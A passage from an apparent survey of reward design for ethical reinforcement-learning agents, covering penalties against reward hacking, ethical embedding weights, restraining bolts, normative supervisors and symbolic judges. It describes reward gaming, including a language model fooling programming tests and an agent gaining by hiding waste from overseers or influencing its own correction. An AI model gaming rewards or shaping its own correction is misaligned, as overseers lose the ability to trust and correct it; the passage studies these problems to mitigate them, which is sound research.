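Both improvements are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward concerned. With r = 0.8, the policy with 2% of visits on the ramp is guaranteed to improve the true reward if it raises the proxy by more than 0.06 standard deviations. The policy with 50% would have to raise the proxy by almost 3 standard deviations. The guarantee does not cover a policy that goes anywhere the base policy never goes. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that almost no type of penalty on action probabilities can provide such a guarantee.

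The table gives the median true returns in their experiments over five training runs, with the best penalty strength for each method.

| Environment | Base policy | KL penalty on action probabilities | χ² penalty on visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
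| Language model | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The language model gives a single response, so penalties on visits and on action probabilities are the same for it, and the only difference is between χ² and KL. All the agents in the last column beat the base policy, whereas agents trained on the proxy without a penalty fell below it in every task. The penalty on visits achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the insulin task, but only about 11% in the pandemic task.

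These figures are favourable because choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward, which designers don't have. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* makes this criticism and also finds a practical fault. A neural network has to estimate how the two policies' visits differ, and in the original experiments it had too little training, so some agents still went where the base policy never did. More training reduced this problem. The paper also proposes training the agent against the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, though designers must still guess that correlation. In tests, this gave better worst-case returns than the original method and competitive true returns.

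A penalty for departing from the base policy also discourages improvements that take the agent far from it. Opryshko and colleagues checked whether any penalty strength could discourage reward gaming without ruling out such improvements. In four small grid tasks, they trained one policy on the true reward, another on the flawed reward, and a third on safe experience to serve as the base. They then looked for a penalty strength at which the first policy would score higher than the other two. In one task they never found one. In the others, the share of training runs with a suitable strength ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the task, the type of penalty and how they made the policies random. They tested only finished policies and did not train any agents with the penalty. The tomato task often had no suitable strength, though Laidlaw and colleagues had succeeded with their own version of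 it, so the outcome probably depends heavily on the base policy.

This is a serious limitation for machine ethics. If the base policy is how households use energy now, and they rarely leave any for a neighbour in a shortage, an agent that does leave some is penalised.

The KL penalty has a further weakness when a test either passes or fails each answer. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that the best policy under such a penalty multiplies the original probability of every passing answer by the same factor. Suppose a language model solves a programming problem honestly 8% of the time and fools the test 2% of the time, so that a fifth of its passing answers are hacks. If optimisation under the penalty raises its pass rate to 86%, hacks will still be a fifth of the passing answers, but they will rise from 2% to about 17% of all answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement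 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the developers of several recent language models have dropped the penalty altogether.

The trusted policy is often a person's, and designers have only a program that has learned to imitate that person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that a KL penalty is less robust in this case, because the agent can exploit unusual actions that the imitator was too uncertain to rule out. The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator, which gives such actions less probability and asks for help when unsure. But people may have to keep supervising the imitator, and there may be no useful policy close enough to it.

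### Learning the reward from people

Instead of writing a reward and correcting it, designers can infer one from what people do or prefer. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from demonstrations and looks for a reward function under which they would be good choices. Learning from preferences starts from comparisons. It usually assumes that the probability of someone preferring run A to run B is

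1 / (1 + e^−(return of A − return of B))

For example, if A's return is higher by 2, people should prefer A about 88% of the time. A program adjusts the reward function to make people's actual choices as likely as possible.

Learning a reward from preferences means designers don't have to write a formula for fairness or comfort, but it requires many comparisons, and the result can be unstable. In experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, agents whose rewards were learned only from preferences sometimes got worse as more comparisons were added, because a small change in the learned reward could produce a very different policy.

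Alcaraz objects that inverse reinforcement learning leaves norms implicit in the learned reward, which makes it hard to check which norms the agent has learned or to change when one of them applies. The method also needs representative data, and people may not hold machines to the same moral standards as the humans in the data. However, Alcaraz expects imitation to be less prone to loopholes than written norms, since people who demonstrate good conduct should not be exploiting any. This is reasonable for an agent that stays close to the demonstrations, but one that optimises a reward inferred from them may still find behaviour that nobody demonstrated. Alcaraz reviewed seven projects that build norm-following agents, most of which learn norms from behaviour, and found that none explicitly mentions reward gaming.

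Demonstrations of the exact task can also be hard to get. Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed to use records of people doing anything at all, such as shopping or wandering about. They assumed that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are trying to achieve. Their method, *ethics shaping* (whose conference version appeared in 2018), estimates how often people take each action in each situation, and uses this to set the agent's ethical reward:

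- −c₁ × D if the agent is more likely than people to take the action, and people almost never take it
- +c₂ × D if the agent is less likely than people to take the action, and people usually take it
- 0 otherwise

D is the KL divergence between the agent's action probabilities and people's in that situation. The designer chooses the weights c₁ and c₂ and the thresholds for "almost never" and "usually".

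Wu and Lin tested this on a robot that had to fetch milk from the far corner of a 10-by-10 grid containing 16 babies, five of them crying. The task reward was 20 for the milk and −1 for every other step, with nothing for comforting a crying baby or avoiding a quiet one. There were 48,620 shortest routes, so the robot could be considerate with few extra steps, if any. With ethics shaping, it hurt fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones. It comforted even more than the simulated people did, because it could plan a whole route while they reacted only to babies next to them. In two driving tasks, agents learned to avoid injured cats and to pick up stranded elderly people, with little change in the number of collisions.

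But Wu and Lin simulated the people in these experiments instead of using human data. Their programs followed ethical rules, with a probability of 0.95 in the milk task. The results show that an agent can learn ethical rules from behaviour that mostly follows them, but not that real people's behaviour mostly follows them.

The method rewards common behaviour, which is ethical only where most people behave ethically. Real drivers often speed, as Chaput points out in *Background knowledge and State of the Art*, and the formula makes this a more serious problem than a little noise in the data. If 70% of drivers speed on some road and the threshold for "usually" is 60%, a car that speeds less often than they do gets a bonus when it speeds. If only 1% of passers-by stop to help a stranger and the threshold for "almost never" is 2%, an agent that stops more often than they do gets a penalty.

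Chaput's other objection, that a single distance hides which value the agent has neglected, also applies to each penalty. Two departures of the same size receive the same penalty, whether the agent has jumped a queue or knocked somebody over.

### Crediting each agent in a group

A shared reward lets agents free-ride, as the wasteful building did in the smart grid. Suppose a team of robots delivers 10 bags of rubbish to a bin, and each robot's reward is the team's total. A robot that did nothing receives the same 10 as the rest, so it has little incentive to change its behaviour. The reward also misleads the robots that worked well, because an idle robot lowers their reward and they may abandon good behaviour to look for something better.

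Rewarding each robot only for the bags it delivers prevents free riding, but a robot can then raise its reward by stealing bags that another was about to deliver. Chaput also describes two robots that meet at a narrow bridge, where each loses by letting the other cross first, so both remain stuck.

The *difference reward*, described earlier, avoids both problems by subtracting the score that the team would have had without the agent.

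Suppose one robot brought in 5 of the team's 10 bags but took 2 of them from a neighbour, who would have delivered them anyway. Without this robot, the team would have delivered 7. Its difference reward is 10 − 7 = 3, so it gains nothing from the theft. A robot that did nothing would get 10 − 10 = 0. A robot that blocked the bridge, so that the team delivered 10 bags instead of 12, would get 10 − 12 = −2.

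A bad estimate of what the score would have been without the agent can lead the agent to steal again. If the estimate is wrongly based on the neighbour's 2 bags staying where they were, the thief's reward rises to 5.

The difference reward also has any flaw that the team score has. At a single step, the score without the agent is the same whatever the agent does, so any action that raises the team score by 1 raises the agent's reward by 1. If robots can raise the count by splitting one bag into two, each robot that does so will get full credit for it.

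## Keeping ethical judgement apart from the task reward

When a robot trains on the sum of a task reward and an ethical reward, success at its task can outweigh the penalty for bad conduct. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for every second it spends on the way and 5 points for shoving a pedestrian aside. If a shove saves ten seconds, it raises the robot's total by 5 points. Its designers could raise the penalty, but they would need to know the most time a shove could save. One remedy is to calculate a penalty that no success at the task can outweigh. Another is to attach a separate device that tracks whether the robot's conduct follows written norms. Designers can also take moral judgement out of the reward and use it to determine which actions the robot may choose from.

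### Calculating a sufficient weight

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, showed how to calculate such a penalty. They start from an *ethical multi-objective Markov decision process*, in which the agent receives three rewards at every step:

- R₀, the individual reward, for progress with the task
- R_N, the normative reward, which is negative when the agent violates a norm and otherwise 0
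- R_E, the evaluative reward, which is positive when the agent does something praiseworthy and otherwise 0

Each reward has its own expected return, written V₀, V_N and V_E. A policy is *ethical* if no other policy has a higher V_N or a higher V_E. It is *ethical-optimal* if it also has the highest V₀ among ethical policies. The task reward therefore matters only when choosing between policies that are equally good on both ethical measures.

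*Ethical embedding* merges the three rewards into one,

R = R₀ + w × (R_N + R_E)

with a weight w that makes every optimal policy under R ethical-optimal. An ordinary learning algorithm can then train on R. Suppose one policy scores 10 on the task and 0 on ethics, and another scores 7 and 2. The second has the higher total if 7 + 2w > 10, so w must exceed 1.5. At exactly 1.5 the two policies tie, and the agent might learn either.

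Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight exists whenever an ethical policy does. An unethical policy always has a lower ethical return than an ethical one, so it can score higher overall only if it has a higher task return. To prevent this, the weight must exceed the policy's task advantage divided by its ethical shortfall, which is 3/2 in the example. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many deterministic policies, so one of these ratios is the largest and any weight above it is sufficient. The algorithm computes only the policies that are best for at least one weight, picks out those with the highest ethical return, and solves for the weight that makes them optimal.

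The weight w on the ethical reward may have to be very large. If a shortcut gains 3 on the task and carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a violation worth −2, the expected ethical shortfall is only 0.002, so w must exceed 1,500 to outweigh the task gain.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the method on a small game in which rubbish blocks an agent's way. The agent receives a task reward of 20 at its destination and −1 elsewhere. It also receives an ethical reward of −10 if it throws the rubbish at another agent and 10 if it pushes the rubbish into a bin. Each of three policies is best for some weight on the ethical reward.

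| Policy | Task return | Norm return | Praise return | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Respects the other agent but ignores the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Puts the rubbish in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The algorithm can therefore return a weight of 0.71. In the environment with the merged reward, an agent trained by Q-learning took the rubbish to the bin on its way.

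### Stealing in order to give

In *Background knowledge and State of the Art*, Chaput objects that praise can offset a violation, because the embedding adds the two together. Suppose an agent steals something to give it away, losing 10 in norm return for the theft and gaining 12 in praise for the gift. Its ethical return is 2, compared with 0 for doing neither. Giving the ethical return a larger weight only widens this gap.

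The guarantee does not cover this case. An ethical policy must be best on both norms and praise, and none exists here, because doing nothing is best on norms and stealing to give is best on praise. If the agent could also buy the gift, buying would have a norm return of 0 and a praise return of 12, and a large enough weight would make the agent buy, whatever the price. The objection applies only where norms and praise conflict, but designers might not notice the conflict. Without the option to buy, the algorithm would choose stealing to give, because it chooses its target policy by the sum of the two ethical returns.

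Chaput also complains that the method merges all moral values into two ethical rewards, which prevents the agent from identifying trade-offs between them. A building in the smart grid would receive one score for praiseworthy conduct, whether it had helped its neighbours or the environment.

The guarantee also applies only to the ethical reward as written. Suppose the rubbish game let the agent pull the rubbish out of the bin and push it back in, earning another 10 each time. Doing this forever would violate no norm and earn the most praise, so it would count as ethical. The algorithm would then find a weight at which the agent did this instead of reaching its destination.

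### Larger environments and uneven violations

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) extended the guarantee to several agents learning together. But the proofs assume that agents observe the whole state and find optimal policies, which is unrealistic in large environments. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) dropped these assumptions but lost the guarantee as a result.

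Their method first trains a group of agents that always put the ethical reward before the individual one. This group's ethical return is the reference. The program then tries a weight halfway between 0 and some large number, trains new agents on the merged reward, and checks whether their ethical return comes close to the reference. If it does, the program tries a smaller weight, and otherwise a larger one. Each try halves the remaining range.

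They tested this on a game with more than 10⁶⁴ states, in which five agents each need 40 apples to survive. Efficient agents have an 85% chance of picking up an apple when they try, and inefficient agents 15%. The agents can put apples into a shared box or take them out. An agent with enough apples receives an ethical reward of 0.7 for donating one and −1 for taking one. It therefore loses 0.3 if it donates an apple and takes it back, which discourages it from doing this to collect the donation reward.

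The search produced a weight of 2.5 when two of the five agents were efficient and about 1.7 when four were. New agents trained with these weights all survived in 100% and 98% of games respectively, compared with 10% and 66% with a weight of 0. Weights of 5 or more cut the agents' individual returns for very little ethical gain, so designers have a reason to look for the smallest weight that works. When only one agent was inefficient, its individual return was −18.1, against −7.9 in the reference group, because the efficient agents had become better at gathering and left it less to pick up. The group's ethical return did not show this difference.

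Designers may also settle for few violations instead of none. A weighted sum then counts ten violations in one episode, or run of a task, as no worse than one violation in each of ten episodes. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, object that good conduct in one episode does not restore a creature harmed in another. They trained agents in Craftax, a survival game in which agents can farm but cows and other harmless animals are easy food, and counted each killing of a harmless animal as a violation. An agent with no ethical reward killed harmless animals in 95% of episodes.

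One of their training methods applies a limit of one kill within each episode. An episode with v kills and a game score of S is worth

S / (1 + e^(−12 × (1.5 − v))) − v

The agent keeps more than 99% of its game score if it kills once in an episode, but less than 1% if it kills twice. High scores in other episodes cannot make up for the loss. Singh and colleagues compared the method with a fixed penalty of 1 per kill, and with a penalty that the program adjusted during training to hold the average at half a kill per episode.

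| Training method | Average game score | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit within each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed penalty of 1 per kill | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The fixed penalty looks worse here than it should because it was too small. A kill was worth about 2.5 points to the agent and the penalty was only 1, and this agent killed almost twice as often overall as the other two. With a fixed penalty of 10, an agent killed in only about 1% of episodes, though its score fell to 31.8. It is fairer to compare the two limits, whose results differ little in this task. In another task, where the violation was cutting too much wood, agents with the limit on the average committed more than one violation in 55% of episodes, compared with 10% for agents with the limit within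 each episode. Each method had only three training runs, and one of the runs in the wood-cutting task collapsed.

### Restraining bolts

A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot express a norm such as "serve every guest exactly one drink", because whether a drink is acceptable depends on what the guest has already had. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) handles such norms with a separate component called a restraining bolt. In the paper's example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. Its own reward is for deliveries, and it cannot recognise guests or remember who has received what. The norm requires it to serve each guest exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors.

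The designers write the norm in a temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A program translates the formula into an *automaton*, a finite set of stages with rules for moving between them. One stage might mean that the first guest has had a drink but no snack. Training then repeats the following steps:

1. The robot acts, for example by taking a juice to a table.
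2. The robot's sensors report its own position and where the people, drinks and snacks are. The bolt's sensors report each guest's identity, age and items received.
3. The bolt moves the automaton to its next stage.
4. The bolt sends the robot the current stage, and an extra reward if the robot has satisfied the formula or made progress towards it.
5. The robot updates its policy from both rewards. It chooses its next action from its own observations and the stage.

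The stage lets the robot tell a guest's first drink from the second. The robot never needs the bolt's sensor readings, and designers can attach the same bolt to a different robot. De Giacomo and colleagues attached the same bolt to different agents in Breakout, an arcade game in which the player clears bricks with a ball. The bolt required agents to clear the columns from left to right. An agent that could only move and another that could also shoot both learned to do so, with different policies.

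In a simulated party with two guests at known, fixed positions, the robot learned to make the four required deliveries after about a minute of training. The proof that the robot can learn an optimal policy requires that the bolt's hidden readings don't help predict what happens next, once the robot's observations and the stage are known. This condition holds if the minor always sits at the same table. If guests changed places, a robot that had learned which table should get no alcohol could serve the wrong person.

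A restraining bolt adds a reward but does not block any actions, and De Giacomo and colleagues do not guarantee that the agent will comply during or after training. They set each experiment's time limit long enough for the agent to find a compliant policy, so the results do not show how often it would fail with less time. The bolt's designers also need to know roughly how large the task rewards are, because if they underestimate them, the agent can get more reward by ignoring the bolt.

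Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, replaced the reward for compliance with a penalty for violations. This removes one opportunity for gaming, which is easiest to see with *contrary-to-duty* norms. These take effect when the agent has violated another norm. For example, a robot should not bump into people, but if it does, it should apologise. A robot with a large enough reward for apologising could gain by bumping into people. If it instead receives a penalty for each bump and another for failing to apologise, apologising avoids the second penalty but never produces a gain. The paper's case studies covered contrary-to-duty norms, exceptions and obligations with a time element.

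Those restraining bolts still needed weights, which designers found by trial and error. Weights are a poor way to express that one norm outranks another. If the penalty is 100 for hurting someone and 1 for blocking a doorway, a robot would hurt someone once to avoid blocking a doorway 101 times. Designers also had to retrain the agent when the norms changed. To address these problems, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, made each norm a separate objective and introduced *ordered* bolts, which can enforce a hierarchy of norms. They report that agents in their case studies complied with a wide range of norms while achieving their goals.

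### Penalties from a theorem prover

Some norms depend on definitions as well as on time. Traffic rules may forbid a car to proceed at a red light but permit it to turn right if this is safe. To apply these rules, a program must classify turning right as proceeding, and perhaps moving within a metre of another object as unsafe. Listing every combination of state and action that violates such rules would take a lot of work, and designers would probably miss some.

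Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses a *theorem prover* for this, a program that derives what follows from a set of facts and rules. When the car is about to turn right at a red light, a labelling program lists the relevant facts, for example that the light is red and a cyclist is half a metre away. A translator combines these with the norms and definitions, and with a rule that the car can take only one action at a time. The prover then checks whether a prohibition on turning right follows. If it does, the car receives an ethical reward of −1 for the turn. Otherwise it receives 0.

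The agent learns two sets of Q-values, one for the task and one for violations. It can combine them with a weight, as in ethical embedding, or it can choose the action with the best task value from among those with the best violation value. Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies count as ethical, because doubling every penalty leaves the ranking of policies the same. The size still matters in practice for an agent that uses a weight, because designers who halve the penalty have to double the weight.

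Neufeld tested this on a small version of Pac-Man, in which the player collects food in a maze and earns 200 extra points for eating a ghost. The norms required benevolence and defined eating a ghost as a breach of it, which has the same effect as the ban in "vegan" Pac-Man, a common test case in this research. Agents trained with the penalties ate an average of 0.142 ghosts per game, while an agent trained only on the game score ate 0.851. The weighted and ordered methods produced the same policy.

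In a larger maze, the agents had to estimate Q-values from a few features of the situation instead of looking them up in a table. The agent that put avoiding violations first stayed where it started, since it could not violate a norm by standing still. Under a strict order, the task influences the choice only when two actions have equal violation values, and estimated values are seldom exactly equal. The weighted agent kept playing and ate few ghosts.

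In the larger maze, the agent's features also caused a fault that a correct prover cannot fix. When Neufeld added a permission to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones, the penalties changed accordingly, but the agent still avoided both because its features only counted nearby ghosts without distinguishing their colours. After Neufeld gave each colour its own feature, the agent ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game and only 0.020 orange ones.

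The prover's verdict is also coarse. Suppose a norm requires action *a*, and a second norm requires *b* if the agent fails to do *a*. An agent that does neither action gets the same penalty as one that does only *b*, so an agent that has failed to do *a* has no incentive to make amends by doing *b*.

### Filtering actions with a normative supervisor

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues originally built this prover-based system in 2021 to restrict an agent's choices. Before the agent acts, the prover in this *normative supervisor* works out which available actions comply with the norms. The supervisor removes the rest, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value. If no action complies, another component scores each one by how much of the set of norms it violates, and the supervisor offers only the least bad. The agent can't choose an action the supervisor has removed, however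 high its task reward.

Neufeld compared the two uses of the prover over 1,000 games in the small maze.

| Training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game score only | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Game score only | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Game score and penalties | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Game score and penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

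The supervisor stopped the first agent from eating ghosts but made it play much worse. The agent's policy relied on eating them, and the supervisor intervened only when it was about to do so. Neufeld compares this to a car that learns that a road is private only when it reaches the entrance, and has to turn back. A car trained with penalties would have taken another route from the start. Training with penalties but without the supervisor's filter leaves some avoidable violations. Combining the two did best on score and games won. A filter also does not improve the policy behind it, since the first agent ate ghosts freely as soon as the supervisor was off.

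The 0.001 in the last row comes from a single ghost that Pac-Man collided with as he ate the pellet that makes ghosts edible. Neufeld treats this as an accident, and it probably was one. But the supervisor judges an action by the facts before it, and the ghost was not yet edible then. An agent that trained under the supervisor and still earned 200 points for each ghost could learn to time its moves this way.

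### Correcting an agent's reasons

A filter can stop a robot from pushing someone into a river, but it is less suited to making the robot rescue someone, since a rescue takes many steps. The master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) handles prohibitions differently from duties. In the thesis, a robot has to carry a parcel over a narrow bridge. People may be standing in its way, and others may have fallen into the water and will drown unless the robot helps.

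The robot's reasoning unit holds *default rules*, which link a fact to an obligation that applies unless a stronger reason overrides it. One rule obliges the robot to rescue a person in the water, and another obliges it not to push a person off the bridge. At each step, the unit identifies the morally relevant facts and derives the obligations from them. If the robot can't fulfil all its obligations, a ranking of the rules determines which takes priority.

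The unit then passes each obligation to a suitable component. For a prohibition, a *shield* removes the actions that would violate it, much as the normative supervisor does. For a duty, a neural network trained for rescues takes over from the one trained for deliveries. When no obligation applies, the robot continues its delivery.

The robot learns its rules from a *moral judge*, such as a group of people with a stake in what the robot does. Suppose the robot has no rule about people in the water and drives past someone who is drowning. The judge tells it that the person being in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds this as a new rule. If the robot already had this rule but ranked it wrongly against another, the judge's feedback would change the ranking. Feedback explicitly corrects a readable list of rules, so people can check what the robot has learned.

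Dargasz argues that reward-based methods tend towards consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make actions right or wrong, because a reward puts a number on outcomes. An agent that acts on reasons can justify its actions if the reasons are good, but those reasons depend on the judge. If the judge ranks rescuing people above not pushing them, a robot may push one person off a bridge to reach another who is drowning. Dargasz considers this arguably justifiable, though many people would not. Evaluating an agent that acts on reasons is harder than counting violations, because it may do the right thing for a bad reason.

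In Dargasz's first tests, the robot learned its rules from feedback and acted on the obligations it derived, but the feedback came from a program with fixed rules instead of a human judge. The tests show that the robot can recover a consistent set of rules from corrections, but human judges might contradict one another or fail to notice what the robot had done.

### What an agent can still exploit

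Under the smart grid rule described earlier, a building does well if it buys at most 100 watt-hours an hour from the national grid. If designers use ethical embedding and praise the building for every hour within the limit, a building that buys 100 every hour, whether it needs them or not, gets the best possible ethical return, and so does one that buys nothing. The choice between these policies then depends on the task reward. If that reward is even slightly higher for having spare energy, the embedding guarantees the wasteful policy.

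With a restraining bolt, designers could replace the hourly limit with a daily one of 1,000 watt-hours, and the automaton would keep count. The building could then buy 1,000 watt-hours just before midnight and another 1,000 just after. If the bolt works by a weighted penalty, the building may also exceed the limit whenever the extra comfort outweighs the penalty.

A normative supervisor with the hourly rule would block any purchase above 100, no matter how cold the building was. A household that expected a cold hour could still prepare by buying 100 an hour until its 500 watt-hour battery was full. Whether this is sensible planning or evasion depends on the rule's purpose, but the prover has access only to the rule itself. An agent may also be able to escape a prohibition by deliberately triggering an exception to it.

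If the building were a reason-based agent, a resident who noticed the waste could tell it that a full battery is a reason not to buy. This would work only if the agent could recognise that the battery was full, and it would not change the rewards of the individual networks. For example, a rescue robot whose network earned a reward for each person it pulled out of the water might let someone slip back in and pull them out again, until the judge noticed and supplied a reason against it. Dargasz lists choosing such rewards as a problem for future work.

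Because the moral judge's approval is not a reward, training does not directly encourage the agent to seek it, but it may still encourage the agent to avoid detection. If the task policy keeps learning while people revise the reasons, the agent gets a higher task return from waste that nobody sees than from waste that leads to a new prohibition. The agent could then gain by influencing its own correction, as in the learning processes that Armstrong and colleagues call riggable.

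## Writing a judge as logical rules

The judges in the previous section mostly check whether an agent has broken a norm. A judge can also grade conduct against moral values, and the grade can be the agent's entire reward. *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* (Chaput, Duval and colleagues, 2021) describes a judge of this kind, built from logical rules and tested in the smart-grid simulator. Chaput's thesis calls it LAJIMA, short for Logic-based Agents for JudgIng Morally-embedded Actions. The judge has a separate program for each moral value, and each program scores every building at every step.

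### Ethicaa, the model for the judges

Chaput and colleagues adapted their judges from Ethicaa, a design for agents that reason explicitly about ethics. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, wanted agents to be able to judge one another as well as themselves. An Ethicaa agent decides what to do in four stages:

1. *Awareness*: it forms beliefs about the situation and works out what it desires.
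2. *Evaluation*: it lists the actions that would satisfy a desire and those it is able to carry out.
3. *Goodness*: it works out which actions are moral. Some of its rules link actions to values (giving to a poor person supports generosity), and others attach a verdict (being generous is moral).
4. *Rightness*: it applies ethical principles that weigh what is moral, desirable and possible, and a ranking of the principles settles any disagreement.

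The last two stages follow a distinction in moral philosophy between theories of the good and theories of the right. Stealing may be bad, but some philosophers would still find it acceptable for a starving orphan to steal an apple.

In the demonstration by Cointe and colleagues, an agent called Robin Hood wants to steal from the rich and court Marian. His principles lead him to give to Paul instead, the only person he believes to be poor. He can judge Little John, who has given to Peter. In a *blind* judgement, Robin Hood uses only his own knowledge. He does not believe that Peter is poor, so he judges Little John unethical. In a *partially informed* judgement, he reasons from some of Little John's knowledge. Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich, and given those beliefs, the gift is ethical. A *fully informed* judgement uses all of the judged agent's beliefs, desires,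 rules and principles.

Before these judgements were used as rewards, agents in *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* used them to form images of one another's ethical behaviour as a basis for cooperation. Duval (2020) connected them to reinforcement learning in the master's thesis *Judgment of Ethics of Behavior for Learning*. Duval's Ethicaa agents act as sages who reward each building, each group of buildings and the neighbourhood as a whole, and the simulator combines these rewards with its own numerical reward.

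LAJIMA judges each building separately and keeps only the third stage of Ethicaa. Its judges assess actions already taken, so they don't need to work out what the building wanted or was able to do. LAJIMA also drops the fourth stage, which used ranked principles to settle conflicts, and takes an average instead. *Apprentissage de comportements éthiques multi-valeurs par combinaison d’agents juges symboliques* (Chaput, Duval and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital critically short of energy. Buying from the national grid normally counts against sustainability, but here comfort should take priority. Designers could give comfort more weight in the average, but that weight would also apply in every other situation.

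### From an action to a reward

At each step, after the buildings have acted, LAJIMA calculates a reward for each of them as follows:

1. Each judge turns the building's observations into beliefs, one for each number. For example, a comfort of 0.23 becomes *comfort(0.23)*.
2. The judge splits the building's action into its six components and converts them to watt-hours. The learning agent sets each component as a fraction of the building's maximum, so if a household with a maximum of 2,500 sets its consumption from the local plant at 0.78, this becomes 1,950 watt-hours.
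3. The judge applies the rules for its value to each component. If any rule counts the component against the value, the verdict is *immoral*. If none does but some rule counts it in favour, the verdict is *moral*. If no rule applies, it is *neutral*.
4. The judge's score is the number of moral verdicts divided by the number of moral and immoral ones. If every verdict is neutral, the score is 0.5.
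5. The building's reward is the average of the judges' scores.

The rules are in a language similar to Prolog, a programming language for logic. One of them reads

`valueSupport(buy_energy(X), "promote_grid_autonomy") :- X <= 100.`

This is the rule about purchases from the national grid described earlier, with X as the amount bought.

*Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* works through an example with two judges and an action of three components.

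| Judge | First component | Second component | Third component | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | moral | neutral | neutral | 1/(1 + 0) = 1 |
| Second | immoral | immoral | moral | 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3 |

The reward is the average of 1 and 1/3, which is 2/3. The two judges disagree about the first component, but the building receives only the average, so it does not detect the disagreement. Neutral verdicts do not count, so the first judge gives the maximum score for a single moral verdict.

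The judges are partially informed in Ethicaa's sense, because they receive only the observations available to the building they are judging. Chaput and colleagues note that giving them data about other buildings would make their verdicts more accurate but reduce privacy.

The buildings learn from these rewards with Q-DSOM, an algorithm that handles continuous observations and actions. It keeps one set of typical situations and another of typical actions, and adjusts both during training. A building finds the typical situation closest to its observations, looks up the best typical action in a table of Q-values, and adds random noise to that action so that it also tries nearby ones.

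### Experiments with LAJIMA

Chaput tested LAJIMA in a small neighbourhood of 20 households, 5 offices and a school, and in a medium one of 80 households, 20 offices and a school. Some simulations used energy needs for every hour of the year, and others repeated an average day. Chaput also varied which judges were active:

- all four throughout
- only one throughout, with a separate scenario for each value
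- affordability alone at first, joined by sustainability at step 2,000, inclusiveness at step 4,000 and security of supply at step 6,000
- all four at first, without sustainability from step 2,000, inclusiveness from step 4,000 and security of supply from step 6,000

The last two arrangements test whether buildings can adapt when society's moral views change. Designers can add or remove a judge without changing the others, whereas an agent that imitates human behaviour would probably have to be retrained on new data.

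Chaput ran each scenario 10 times and scored each run by the average reward across all buildings at the end. Scores were consistently close to 1 with only the affordability judge or only the supply judge, and about 0.5 with only the inclusiveness judge.

The 2023 article describes simulations of 10,000 steps, each run 20 times. When all four judges were active throughout, the average reward rose for most of the simulation but fell towards the end, largely because the inclusiveness score dropped. When the judges joined one at a time, buildings still learned to act more sustainably and did slightly better on inclusiveness. Rewards varied most for the school, which can move 82 times as much energy as a household.

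Changes in the overall reward are a poor measure of adaptation, because the reward is an average that shifts whenever a judge joins or leaves. Suppose a building scores 0.5 on inclusiveness and 1 on the other three values. Its reward is 0.875, but if the inclusiveness judge leaves, the reward rises to 1 without any change in behaviour. The article also plots the separate scores for each value, which are better evidence of adaptation.

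Chaput compared the two neighbourhood sizes with a Wilcoxon test, which checks whether one set of scores tends to be higher than another. The p-value was 0.74, so a difference at least as large as the one observed would be common even if size had no effect. Chaput concludes that the approach is scalable. The 2023 article draws the same conclusion from a different test, with a p-value of 0.83.

But a high p-value does not establish that two things are the same, because the scores may have varied too much, or the runs may have been too few, to detect a difference. To support the claim, Chaput could have decided in advance how large a drop in score would matter, such as 0.05, and then shown that the data ruled out a drop of that size. Even this would cover only an increase from 26 buildings to 101. The article's observation that running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of buildings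 is more useful evidence, though it concerns computing time and not how the agents behaved.

Chaput and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, and their conference slides acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee moral compliance.

### What the rules actually reward

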